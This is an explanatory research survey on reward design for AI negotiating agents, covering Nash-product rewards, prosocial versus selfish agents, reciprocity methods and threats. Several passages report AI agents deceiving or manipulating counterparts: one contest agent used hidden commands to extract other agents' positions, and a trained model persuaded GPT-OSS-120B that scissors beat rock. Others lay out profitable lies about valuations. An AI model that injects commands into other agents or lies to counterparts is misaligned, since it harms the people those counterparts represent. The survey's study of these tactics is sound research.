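No published study appears to have trained a language model to bargain with the Nash product as its reward. The closest work, *GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), trained a 3-billion-parameter model for ordinary chat, using as the reward the square root of the product of two scores, called user welfare and LLM welfare. Both scores include answer quality. The user's score also penalises long answers and slow reasoning, while the model's also rewards setting out its reasoning in a required format.

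They compared this reward with an equally weighted sum of the same two scores. On mathematics questions, training on the product gave averages of 0.417 for the user and 0.611 for the model, compared with 0.292 and 0.626 after training on the sum. The lower score rose a lot and the higher one fell slightly, as the logarithm's weights would predict. More surprisingly, training on the product also gave a higher total on all four sets of questions, even though the other model had been trained on that total. The product may have been easier to learn from.

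This is weak evidence about negotiation, because good answers serve both "parties", one party is a set of formatting and cost targets chosen by the designers, and neither can walk away. Human raters preferred the product-trained model to the original, but Zhu and colleagues did not ask them to rate the model trained on the sum. Some other work on language models uses Nash bargaining for another purpose. For example, *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a method that uses it to balance competing training objectives within a single model.

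Developers could run the missing experiment with existing tools. In a simulated game with known point values, a few lines of code can list every division and find the one with the highest product of gains. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides a program that generates games among several parties, with varying size and difficulty. The negotiators in the paper's experiments are purely self-interested, but the games also allow negotiators who maximise total welfare or the smallest payoff.

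Singh and colleagues trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to turn a description of both parties into a pair of payoffs, which avoids searching through all possible deals. They steered the model's last steps towards a higher Nash product. It reached 99.45 per cent Nash efficiency on artificial problems and 88.67 per cent on the game with books, hats and balls, but only 54.24 per cent on a set of human negotiations over camping supplies. The model proposes how much each side should gain and does not negotiate. It also needs information about both parties' preferences and alternatives, which a real counterpart may keep private or misstate.

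## What happens when a prosocial agent meets a selfish one

An agent that gives weight to the other side's payoff may lose out to one that does not. Hughes and colleagues called their guilt-averse agents exploitable for this reason. In a negotiation, however, the selfish agent needs the prosocial one to agree. *Prosocial or Selfish?*, the 2018 experiment with contract negotiators, tested small networks of both types in nearly every combination.

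### Six clauses and four agents

The contract could include up to six clauses, and the two sides had to agree on which ones. Each clause was worth a positive or negative number of points to each side. A side's positive values added up to 12 and its negative values to −12, so its best possible contract was worth 12 points. The agents took turns proposing complete contracts. An agent accepted a proposal by repeating it, and the negotiation failed if there was no deal after 30 proposals. The network decided only how many clauses to change in the other side's proposal. A fixed rule then made the changes that most helped the agent's own side.

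Selfish agents received their own points as the reward. Prosocial agents did too, but only if the deal was Pareto-optimal and both sides had a positive score. For any other deal they received −0.5, the same as for no deal. This is a weak kind of prosociality, because among the deals that qualify, the agent still gets the highest reward from the one that is best for itself.

Sunder and colleagues trained three pairs of agents: two prosocial, two selfish, and one of each. The prosocial agent trained with another prosocial agent was the most generous, and the selfish agent trained with another selfish agent was the most selfish. The two from the mixed pair fell in between and are listed in the table as mildly generous and mildly selfish.

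Each pairing played 30,000 test negotiations. The table shows the row agent's average score against the column agent, as a fraction of 12 points. An asterisk marks agents that had trained together, and a dash marks a pairing without a result.

| | Most generous | Mildly generous | Mildly selfish | Most selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most generous | 0.65 and 0.66* | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Mildly generous | 0.68 | – | 0.55* | 0.50 |
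| Mildly selfish | 0.71 | 0.73* | – | 0.42 |
| Most selfish | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.54 and 0.69* |

The selfish agent outscored the prosocial one in every mixed pairing. In the most lopsided pairing, the most generous agent scored 0.44 and the most selfish scored 0.75. Their total of 1.19 was the same as when the two prosocial agents met as strangers, so selfishness changed only how the points were divided.

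The combined score fell sharply only when two selfish agents that had not trained together met. They agreed in 59 per cent of negotiations and scored 0.90 in total, while every other pair of strangers agreed at least 90 per cent of the time. Selfish agents that had trained together agreed in 88 per cent of negotiations because one of them had learned to give in, scoring 0.54 to its partner's 0.69. The researchers used the tougher of the two in the tests with strangers.

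Prosocial agents sometimes proposed clauses that hurt themselves, and a selfish partner was more likely than a prosocial one to refuse a clause that hurt both sides. In one negotiation, clause 2 was worth 12 points to the first side, clause 6 was worth 12 to the second, and clause 4 was worth -1 to each. Two prosocial agents signed a contract with all three clauses, worth 10 points to one side and 5 to the other. A prosocial agent and a selfish one, given the same values, left out clause 4 and scored 11 and 6.

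### Choosing an agent to face a stranger

In these scores, a selfish agent is not always the best choice for a principal who cares only about its own payoff. The selfish agents did better against the most generous agent, earning 0.71 to 0.75 compared with 0.65 to 0.68 for the prosocial ones. But against the most selfish agent, the separately trained selfish agent earned 0.42, less than the 0.44 and 0.50 earned by the prosocial agents.

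Game theorists call this pattern Chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, both end up worse off than a driver who swerves. The best choice therefore depends on what the other side is likely to do.

The fairest comparison is between the mildly generous and the mildly selfish agent, since neither had trained with the most generous or the most selfish one. Suppose the counterpart is the most generous agent with probability *q* and the most selfish one otherwise. The mildly selfish agent earns 0.71*q* + 0.42(1 − *q*) on average, and the mildly generous one earns 0.68*q* + 0.50(1 − *q*). The mildly selfish agent is the better choice for the principal only if *q* is above 8/11, or about 73 per cent. If the alternative is the most generous agent instead of the mildly generous one, the threshold drops to 25 per cent.

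Each pairing had 30,000 negotiations, so these differences are not sampling noise, but some are so small that retraining the networks could reverse them. The pattern also does not fully hold against the mildly selfish agent, where the most selfish agent scored 0.48, slightly more than the most generous agent's 0.45.

In Chicken, a driver gains by convincing the other that they will not swerve. Similarly, a principal would gain from a reputation for using stubborn agents, and would lose by announcing that its agent is generous, because the counterpart could then safely send a selfish one. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) instead treats toughness as a matter of degree. In its model, each side chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always brings a greater risk of breakdown. The only equilibrium is an equal split, unless the two sides differ. For example, if one side is more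 risk-averse, it gets less.

Sunder and colleagues also trained an agent that could switch between the four behaviours during a negotiation. It practised against all four agents, and its reward was the sum of both sides' scores. It learned to start out mildly selfish and become more generous later, and it never used the most selfish behaviour. It scored 0.54 against the most selfish agent, higher than any of the strangers had, and 0.64 against the most generous one.

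### People and language models as counterparts

The researchers then asked 38 colleagues to negotiate with the agents, which gave about 100 negotiations per agent:

| Agent | Agreement | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most generous | 87% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Mildly generous | 93% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Mildly selfish | 72% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Most selfish | 74% | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Switching | 88% | 0.57 | 0.56 |

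The agents' scores were almost equal, from 0.57 to 0.61, but people scored 0.57 to 0.62 with the prosocial agents and only 0.39 to 0.44 with the selfish ones. If failed negotiations count as 0, which fits the other figures, the prosocial agents scored between 0.6 and 0.7 per completed deal and the selfish ones about 0.8. But the selfish agents failed to reach a deal in more than a quarter of negotiations, and so lost almost all of this advantage. The selfish agents in the experiment by Chawla and colleagues had the same problem.

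The incentives probably made people more stubborn than they would be with money at stake. Participants earned a reward for each negotiation in which they outscored the agent, regardless of how many points they won, so someone who expected to finish behind lost nothing by refusing a deal.

No published study appears to have repeated this comparison with trained language models. The closest evidence comes from models instructed to behave in a certain way. In the ultimatum games of *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), pairs told to be fair always agreed, a greedy model and a selfless one agreed 95 per cent of the time, and two greedy models agreed 93.7 per cent of the time. If selfish agents rarely fail to agree, a self-interested principal has less reason to send a prosocial one.

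Language models also tend to be accommodating unless told otherwise. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of three trade coloured chips that each player valued differently. In games with three types of chip, groups of GPT-4o agents captured 62 per cent of the possible gains and groups of people captured 59 per cent. The models made more generous offers than people did, though, and accepted most of the offers they received. A person might take advantage of this, but the researchers never put people and models in the same group.

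*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language-model agents negotiated in a conquest game where players could make and break alliances. People accepted a deal without a counteroffer 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 67.6 per cent for the agents, and people were less reliable partners. The researchers then used these findings to rewrite the agents' instructions, and the agents' win rate rose from 22.2 to 32.7 per cent.

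### Lying about values

A counterpart can exploit an agent by lying about what it wants, even if it isn't stubborn. In the earlier example, a buyer with a limit of 200 claimed a limit of 160, which lowered a fair-minded seller's price from 150 to 130. The same lie works on an agent that maximises the Nash product, because its best price is also the midpoint between the seller's cost and the buyer's claimed limit.

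A buyer that understates its value risks losing the deal if it doesn't know the seller's cost. Suppose the cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200, the seller's agent reports it truthfully, and the price is halfway between this cost and the buyer's claim. A buyer who claims 100 + *w* gets a deal with probability *w*/100 and gains *w* − 0.0075*w*² on average. Claiming its true value of 200 (*w* = 100) earns the buyer 25. The best lie is to claim about 167, which earns 33.3. The seller's average gain then falls from 25 to 11.1, and a third of the worthwhile sales no longer happen.

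Agents that maximise the sum are vulnerable in a different way, because they give each item to whoever claims to value it more. In the game with peppers, cherries and strawberries, an item could be worth from 0 to 10 points. A counterpart that claimed to value everything at 10 would take every item that the agent valued at less than 10.

A fixed total limits this kind of exaggeration. In the game with books, hats and balls, each player's values for the whole pool must add up to 10. The human who valued a book at 2, a hat at 1 and the ball at 1 could claim that the hats were worthless and the ball was worth 4. This would win the human the ball, which both players valued equally. But no whole-number claim would win both the books and the hats, because outbidding the program on the hats would take 9 of the 10 points.

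The best lie to tell someone who wants a fair deal is often that you have the same preferences. *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) illustrates this with three apples and three oranges. One person values every piece of fruit at $5. The other values each apple at $10 and doesn't care about oranges. A fair division gives the second person two apples and the first person everything else, so each person's share is worth $20 to them. If the second person claims to like all fruit equally, they can take the three apples and leave the three oranges, and the split looks even. The liar's share is then worth $30 to them, while the honest person's is worth $15.

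They then asked 75 people to imagine such a negotiation and showed everyone the same offer. When the other side had falsely claimed to share their preferences, 88 per cent accepted. When it had stated its preferences honestly, only 58 per cent did, because people could see that it was keeping most of the gain. No real money was at stake, but the result suggests that a bargainer who judges fairness by what the other side says may reject an honest offer and accept a dishonest one that is no better.

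### When both sides can lie

Economists have studied bargaining in which both parties misreport their preferences and a rule treats the reports as true. In 1979, Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed how this works when the rule divides a single good by maximising the Nash product. This gives a larger share to the less risk-averse party, so each party gains by claiming to be less risk-averse than it is.

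Suppose two parties divide $300. The first is risk-averse, and its utility is the square root of the money it receives. The second party's utility is proportional to the money it receives. If the first party gets *x* dollars, the Nash product is √*x* × (300 − *x*), which is highest at *x* = 100. If the first party claims that its utility is also proportional to money, the product becomes *x* × (300 − *x*), which is highest when each gets $150. This simplifies an example from Gómez (2003), *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*. As long as neither side can claim to enjoy risk, each does best to claim to be indifferent to it, whatever the other side does, so they split the money equally.

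Gómez also considered what happens if a party can claim to enjoy risk. Many outcomes then become possible. In the example, the first party could get anything from $75 to $150, and whoever can commit to a claim first has the advantage.

The Nash product limits how much an honest party can lose to a liar. When the parties divide a fixed pile of goods and can settle close cases with a coin toss, each gets at least half the utility it reports for having everything. The program in the game with books, hats and balls could therefore expect at least 5 of its 10 points if it reported its values truthfully, whatever the human claimed. An agent that maximises the sum of utilities could end up with nothing. The guarantee is less useful against a false reservation value. The seller who believes the buyer's limit is 160 gets half of a surplus of 60, when the real surplus is 100.

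Parties can also lie about which goods they prefer. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, proved that such lying can lead to any division that a market could produce if both parties had equal budgets and traded on their true preferences. Each of these divisions is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party would gain by changing its own lie. Sobel later proved the same, in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, for a rule that rescales each party's utility and maximises the sum.

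In the game with books, hats and balls, the program would spend its budget on the hats and the human on the books, and they would toss a coin for the ball. Each would average 6.5 points, the best possible even result. In this equilibrium, both players tell the lie that one side told in the fruit example, and they claim the same preferences. Many divisions are therefore equally good according to their reports, and the tie-breaking rule must pick the right one.

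Mutual lying can therefore be harmless, but *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) points out that it can also lead to outcomes that are not even Pareto-optimal. The good equilibrium also requires both sides to choose their lies well, which an agent trained to state its true values will not do.

A trading platform could remove the incentive to lie by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. Each side's report would then affect whether the sale goes ahead, but not the price that side pays or receives. But in the sale where the seller's limit is 100 and the buyer's is 200, the buyer would pay 100 and the seller would receive 200, so the platform would have to supply the other 100.

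### Results from negotiation competitions

Since 2010, researchers have run a yearly competition that tests automated negotiators against opponents designed by other people. *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply-chain league that ranked agents only by profit. One of the three joint winners, AlmostEqualAgent, aimed to share the surplus proportionally and reach agreements quickly. It scored 1.0892, against 1.0896 and 1.0895 for the other two. For 2026, the organisers planned to reward agents in another league for how well they deceived their opponents, as well as for the deals they made.

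In a separate competition, 253 people wrote instructions for negotiators that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, analysed about 120,000 of their negotiations. Agents with warmer instructions, which stressed friendliness and empathy, got less out of each deal but made more deals. They earned more overall when there were several issues to trade. Agents with more dominant instructions got more out of each deal, but the total was somewhat lower.

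These measures describe an agent's manner, so an agent that scores as warm may still be trying to win. The overall winner, which prepared carefully before each negotiation, ranked in the 99th percentile for the total value it created and the 93rd for the value it kept. The agent that kept the most value used hidden commands to make its counterparts reveal their positions. Counterparts' ratings of the experience also put it among the worst 4 per cent of agents.

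Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*, compares the two goals directly, using a 2022 league that gave one prize for an agent's own utility and another for social welfare, the sum of both sides' utilities. One agent won both. Renting later reran the tournament after a team had fixed its faulty agent. The results for five of the 19 agents were as follows, with ranks in brackets:

| Agent | Own utility | Counterparts' utility | Sum | Agreement |
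|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 0.739 (1st) | 0.696 | 1.435 (6th) | 89% |
| CompromisingAgent | 0.698 (6th) | 0.802 | 1.500 (3rd) | 95% |
| Agent007 | 0.660 (8th) | 0.851 | 1.511 (1st) | 99% |
| AgentFish | 0.590 (16th) | 0.911 | 1.501 (2nd) | almost 100% |
| SmartAgent | 0.551 (19th) | 0.362 | 0.913 (19th) | 57% |

Across all 19 agents, the rank correlation between own utility and social welfare was about 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Part of that correlation arises because social welfare includes the agent's own utility. The correlation between an agent's own utility and its counterparts' utility was only about 0.19, so generosity was a poor predictor of an agent's own result. AgentFish gave away too much, while SmartAgent failed to reach agreement so often that both it and its counterparts did badly.

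Renting also treated the choice of agent as a game, in which each principal picks one of the 19. Here are the average scores for three of them, again with each row showing that agent's own score:

| | Against AgentFish | Against ChargingBoul | Against SmartAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFish | 0.772 | 0.540 | 0.438 |
| ChargingBoul | 0.943 | 0.809 | 0.427 |
| SmartAgent | 0.994 | 0.556 | 0.219 |

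If the principals can choose only between AgentFish and SmartAgent, the game is Chicken, because each does better by choosing the agent the other doesn't choose. If the choice is between AgentFish and ChargingBoul, each should choose ChargingBoul whatever the other does. Two copies of ChargingBoul also earn more in total than two copies of AgentFish. The Chicken pattern thus depends on tough agents failing to agree with each other, which a well-designed tough agent can avoid.

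When principals could choose any of the 19 agents, Renting found two pairings of identical agents in which neither side would gain by switching agents. Two copies of SuperAgent earned 0.767 each, and two copies of MiCROAgent earned 0.820 each. MiCROAgent, which had finished only tenth in the tournament, uses a very simple strategy. It first offers its best outcome and makes a small concession only when its counterpart makes a new offer.

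## Cooperating only with those who cooperate

MiCROAgent's rule of conceding only when its counterpart makes a new offer is a simple form of reciprocity. Supporters of reciprocity argue that prosocial agents lose out because they give weight to a selfish counterpart's payoff no matter how much it takes. They believe an agent should pursue joint welfare only while its counterpart cooperates.

The best-known rule of this kind is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tennant and colleagues used, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Over ten rounds, a player who always defects earns 40 points against an unconditional cooperator but only 13 against tit-for-tat, when cooperating with tit-for-tat throughout would have earned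 30. Tit-for-tat scores 9 against the defector, 1 point less than if it had defected from the start.

Bargaining is harder, because no offer comes labelled as cooperation or defection.

### Tit-for-tat with learned policies

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, adapted tit-for-tat to games in which cooperating takes a sequence of moves. One of their test games was Coins, in which two players, each with a colour, move around a five-by-five grid. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Their combined score is highest when neither takes the other's coins.

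Their method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, has four steps:

1. In training, one pair of small networks plays for the sum of both scores and learns to collect only coins of its own colour. Another pair plays for its own scores and learns to grab everything. The agent keeps both policies.
2. In a real game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. If its partner makes a move that this policy would not have made, the agent simulates how the game would continue with and without that move. The difference in the partner's expected score is a debit, which the agent adds to a running total.
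3. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the greedy policy. It uses more simulations to choose a punishment long enough to cost the partner more than it gained.
4. The agent then resets the total to zero and cooperates again.

The table shows the results in Coins. The second column compares the agent's score when it plays a greedy player with what a greedy agent would have scored in its place. The third shows how much the partner gains or loses by cooperating instead of grabbing.

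| Agent | Score with its own copy | Relative score against a greedy player | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always greedy | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Tit-for-tat did almost as well with a copy of itself as the cooperative agent did with its own, and it lost far less to a greedy player. It was also the only one of the three that made cooperating worthwhile for its partner.

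Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried a stricter agent that turned greedy forever after its partner's first unexpected move. It scored only 2 when paired with a copy of itself, because it mistook harmless differences in play for cheating. Tit-for-tat avoids most of these mistakes because its debit measures what the partner gained. If the partner takes an unexpected but equally good route to its own coin, the debit is zero on average.

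They then trained a new selfish learner against each fixed agent. The learner took coins from the cooperative and greedy agents but cooperated with tit-for-tat, which left both players better off. So even a selfish principal would do better with the tit-for-tat agent, if the counterpart can learn.

The method is easier to use in Coins than in a negotiation for two reasons. The agent knows what each coin is worth to its partner, whereas a seller rarely knows what a buyer would pay. Coins also has only one sensible way to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that players who could share the gains in different ways would first have to agree on how to do so. In a sale, every price gives the same sum, so training a cooperative policy on the sum does not single out a price from which to measure a debit. The designer can train that policy on another objective, such as inequity aversion,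 and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

### Advantage Alignment

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained reciprocity into a single policy, so their agent does not need a separate mechanism for switching policies. They designed a game for this, Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins in each of several rounds. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their demands. Both players then see both hands, so each can tell whether the other lied.

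The players do best if they tell the truth and always give all ten coins to the player with the winning hand. This earns them 100 points per round, or 50 each on average. If both always demand everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on their own payoffs, using self-play and a multi-agent version of GRPO. All of them became greedy in Trust-and-Split and two other games. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models were less cooperative after training than before.

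They then changed the update with a method called Advantage Alignment. An ordinary update scores each move by its advantage, meaning how much better the agent did after it than in comparable attempts. Advantage Alignment uses this number instead:

A + β × S × B

A is the agent's advantage from the move, and B is the counterpart's. S is the sum of the agent's advantages from earlier in the game, with recent ones weighted most, and β sets the strength of the extra term.

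Suppose a move lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the counterpart's by 3. If the game has gone well for the agent, β × S might be 0.5. The total is then −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, and the update makes the generous move more probable. If the game has gone badly and β × S is −0.5, the total is −2.5 and the move becomes less probable. The update resembles a joint-surplus reward in which the weight on the counterpart's payoff is positive after the counterpart has treated the agent well and negative after it has treated the agent badly. The method's derivation assumes that the counterpart tends to choose moves that give it a high payoff, so treating it well only when it cooperates should make it cooperate more.

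The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, eight times with each kind of reward. These are the average points per round in Trust-and-Split, with each row showing that agent's own score:

| | Against own-payoff agent | Against sum-trained agent | Against Advantage Alignment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Sum of payoffs | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
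| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

The agents trained on the sum did nearly perfectly with each other but scored only 17.5 against a greedy agent. Advantage Alignment agents scored 26.2 against the same greedy agent, almost as much as a second greedy agent would have. But they also took more than their share from the sum-trained agents.

A principal choosing between a greedy agent and a reciprocal one trained with Advantage Alignment faces a stag hunt if its counterpart has the same two options. The greedy agent does slightly better against a greedy counterpart, averaging 27.5 to the reciprocal agent's 26.2, but the reciprocal agent does much better against a reciprocal counterpart, averaging 41.6 to 30.0. On these averages, the reciprocal agent is the better choice if more than about 10 per cent of counterparts are reciprocal too. The threshold is uncertain because results varied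 a lot between training runs. The greedy agent does better if many counterparts cooperate unconditionally.

A harder test is an opponent that trains to exploit the agent. Piche and colleagues first trained a model on its own payoff against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with low reasoning effort. The trained model learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes by convincing it that scissors beat rock and that the trained model should therefore get the coins. When they trained another model in the same way against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it found no way to exploit the agent and learned to cooperate.

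Without the extra term, every run became greedy. Even with it, two of the eight runs did, and training failed completely on a model from another family, Olmo 3, which began to produce malformed text. The game also makes reciprocity unusually easy by revealing both hands after each round, whereas a buyer who claims a limit of 160 seldom has to prove it afterwards.

### Learning reciprocity from one's own reward

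Advantage Alignment needs the counterpart's payoffs during training but not afterwards. Two experiments from 2026 produced cooperation without those payoffs, though both used small networks rather than language models.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) changed only the agents' training partners. Each agent played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma for its own payoff. Half of its games were against another learning agent and half were against fixed strategies drawn at random, and it had to infer which kind of partner it faced from that partner's moves. The learning agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they learned to defect when the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told them who their partner was.

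Uncertainty about the partner matters because agents trained with it learn to adapt during a game. An adaptable agent is open to pressure, so two of them push each other towards cooperation, which Weis and colleagues call mutual extortion. Some variety in partners may not be enough, since Piche and colleagues' models also practised against earlier versions of themselves but still became greedy without the extra term.

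In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) instead had the agent estimate what it would earn in its counterpart's place. The agent learns what it would earn from any pair of moves and how its counterpart is likely to respond to each of its own, then swaps the roles to make the estimate. Adding this estimate to its own expected payoff gives a cooperative policy, and subtracting it gives a punishing one. As in Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, the agent punishes for a fixed time when a running total passes a threshold, but here the total tracks the agent's losses rather than its counterpart's gains.

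In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that used only the cooperative policy scored 0.7 against a selfish learner's 3.7. When the agent could switch policies, the pair earned 5.99 of a possible 6 points per round, compared with 2 for two selfish learners. Switching was less useful in a two-player version of the river-cleaning game, where the main difficulty was coordinating the work. The total was 14 for two selfish learners, 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the purely cooperative one, but the results varied too much between runs to rank the three pairs confidently.

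Swapping roles works only if the two sides want similar things. Morri and colleagues found that it still worked when the players' payoffs differed in size but ranked the outcomes in the same order. In the game with books, hats and balls, a program rewarded mainly for hats would treat the human as wanting hats too, and would miss the trade that makes both better off.

### Refusing unfair offers at random

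In a one-off sale, an agent can punish a greedy counterpart only by refusing the deal, which means giving up its own gain too. Refusing anything below an even split would discourage greed, but two agents with slightly different ideas of an even split might never trade.

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a compromise in which an agent accepts unfair terms only if the other side also ends up with less than a fair deal would have given it. In its example, a fair deal is worth 12 to each player and failure is worth 8 to each. An agent should reject a deal worth 9 to itself and 14 to the other player, but it can accept one worth 10 to itself and 11 to the other, because the other player would have done better by being fair. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later post, formalises the idea by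 giving each player a set of outcomes that it considers fair.

The 2013 post did not explain how to find such a deal when the two sides are dividing a fixed sum. Yudkowsky's page *Ultimatum Game* (2016) does this by making refusal random. If 50 out of 100 is fair and the counterpart demands a larger amount *d*, the agent accepts with probability (50/*d*)^1.01, which gives:

| Counterpart's demand | Chance of acceptance | Counterpart's average gain | Agent's average gain |
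|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 83% | 49.9 | 33.3 |
| 70 | 71% | 49.8 | 21.4 |
| 80 | 62% | 49.8 | 12.4 |
| 90 | 55% | 49.7 | 5.5 |

If the counterpart demands 70, the agent accepts with a probability just under 5/7, so the counterpart averages slightly less than the 50 it could have had for certain. The exponent of 1.01 makes this average fall slightly as the demand grows. Small, honest disagreements rarely prevent a deal. A counterpart that sincerely believes it deserves 51 still gets a deal 98 per cent of the time.

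Large disagreements are wasteful. When the counterpart demands 70, refusals destroy an average of 29 of the 100 available, and the agent bears nearly all of the loss. A reply to the 2013 post suggests a less wasteful rule, under which each side gets what the other considers fair for it. In this case the agent would get 30 and the counterpart 50, and only 20 would go to waste. But the counterpart would get 50 however much it demanded, so it would have no reason to demand less. Yudkowsky's rule wastes more so that the counterpart does have a reason to moderate its demands.

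### Making refusal credible

Random refusal deters only a counterpart that expects it. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, another LessWrong post, describes an employee who told their boss before an annual review that they would stay at the company with a probability of 100 per cent after the top rating, 90 per cent after an average one and 50 per cent after the worst. The employee got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss never saw the roll and had to trust that the employee would have followed it. One commenter warned that many workplaces would treat such an announcement as a nasty trick.

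Language models can't be relied on to refuse low offers. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models for the lowest share they would accept in the ultimatum game. Average answers ranged from 0.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to 47 per cent for a small Mistral model, and four of the six were below 17 per cent. These were mostly small models, and newer ones may answer differently.

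Training on the agent's own payoff could make this worse. Accepting 30 earns more than refusing it, so the update will favour acceptance unless the practice partner responds to refusals with better offers. A developer may find it easier to put the refusal rule in ordinary code outside the model, where training cannot weaken it and a counterpart could inspect it.

Other agents' leniency can also undermine the rule. Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent that has a 70 per cent chance of accepting $3 out of $10, so a proposer who offers it $3 averages $4.90, less than the $5 from a fair offer. If some agents accept 90 per cent of the time instead, the low offer averages $6.30 with each of them. When these lenient agents make up more than 1 in 14 of the population, the proposer does better by offering everyone $3. The tougher agents would have to refuse more often to make fair offers the better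 choice again, and would lose more deals as a result.

People refuse more often than the rule requires. In one set of experiments that Yudkowsky cites, they accepted an offer of $3 out of $10 only 45 per cent of the time, which left the proposer with an average of $3.15.

The rule also assumes a single final offer. If the counterpart can try again, it can demand 90, which the agent accepts 55 per cent of the time, and ask for 50 if the agent refuses. It then averages about 72. The agent could close this loophole by making every refusal final, but it would then miss offers that improve for real reasons, such as when a seller's other buyer drops out. Samin (2024) suggests, in the comments on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, that an agent should turn down every low offer until the counterpart reaches its limit, and only then decide at random. The agent would still have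 to recognise when the counterpart had really reached its limit.

### Cheating, honest disagreement and single encounters

An agent has to know how large the surplus is to spot an unfair offer. A reciprocal agent is therefore as easy to deceive about valuations as a fair-minded or Nash-product agent, because it never recognizes such a lie as defection.

The opposite mistake is to punish an honest counterpart. If one agent considers equal gains fair and the other wants to maximise the sum, each may see the other's proposals as cheating. Two tit-for-tat agents could keep punishing each other even though both mean to cooperate. A higher threshold for punishment prevents some of this, but lets an agent that really is cheating take more before the other reacts. Stastny and colleagues instead let a tit-for-tat agent recognise several welfare functions as cooperative.

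Reciprocity also works best in long relationships. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a player who knows which round is the last can cooperate nine times and then defect, scoring 31 against tit-for-tat. Many commercial negotiations have only one round. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent language models in four social dilemmas and found that all of them always defected when they played only once. Repeating the game increased cooperation, but it fell sharply when the models faced a variety of partners.

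Some models play badly even in repeated games. *SODE* (Jung, Oh et al., 2026) studied small open models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Instruction-tuned models were often reluctant to retaliate, which left them open to exploitation, while reasoning models tended to chase immediate gains. Reminding the models to maximise their total payoff over all rounds made several reasoning models reciprocate more, so the problem was at least partly short-sightedness rather than inability.

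Tewolde and colleagues had the most success with arrangements that build conditional cooperation into the game. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If both players sign a contract requiring a lone defector to pay the cooperator 2, cooperating earns 2 whatever the other player does, and defecting earns only 1. A mediator can have a similar effect. It plays for anyone who delegates the decision to it, cooperating if both players have delegated and defecting if only one has. Both arrangements make it safe to cooperate with a stranger, even if the players will never meet again.

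## How each objective responds to threats

A party makes a threat when it says that, unless it gets its way, it will harm the other side by doing something it would otherwise have no reason to do. For example, a supplier might say it will pay for advertisements attacking a retailer unless the retailer accepts its terms. If the retailer refuses and the supplier carries out the threat, both lose.

Suppose an agent and its counterpart can divide a surplus of 100, and the counterpart demands all of it. If the agent refuses, there is no deal, and the counterpart carries out an attack that lowers its own payoff by 10 and the agent's by 20. The agent gets 0 and the counterpart gets 100 if the agent gives in, compared with −20 and −10 if it refuses. A designer needs to know whether an agent trained on a given objective will give in to such threats, and whether it will learn to make them.

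An agent rewarded only for its own payoff gives in to the threat, because giving in leaves it with 0 instead of −20. It would even give up to another 20 to avoid the threatened loss. A penalty for failed negotiations, like the one Tabacof and Joglekar used, lets every counterpart inflict a loss just by walking away.

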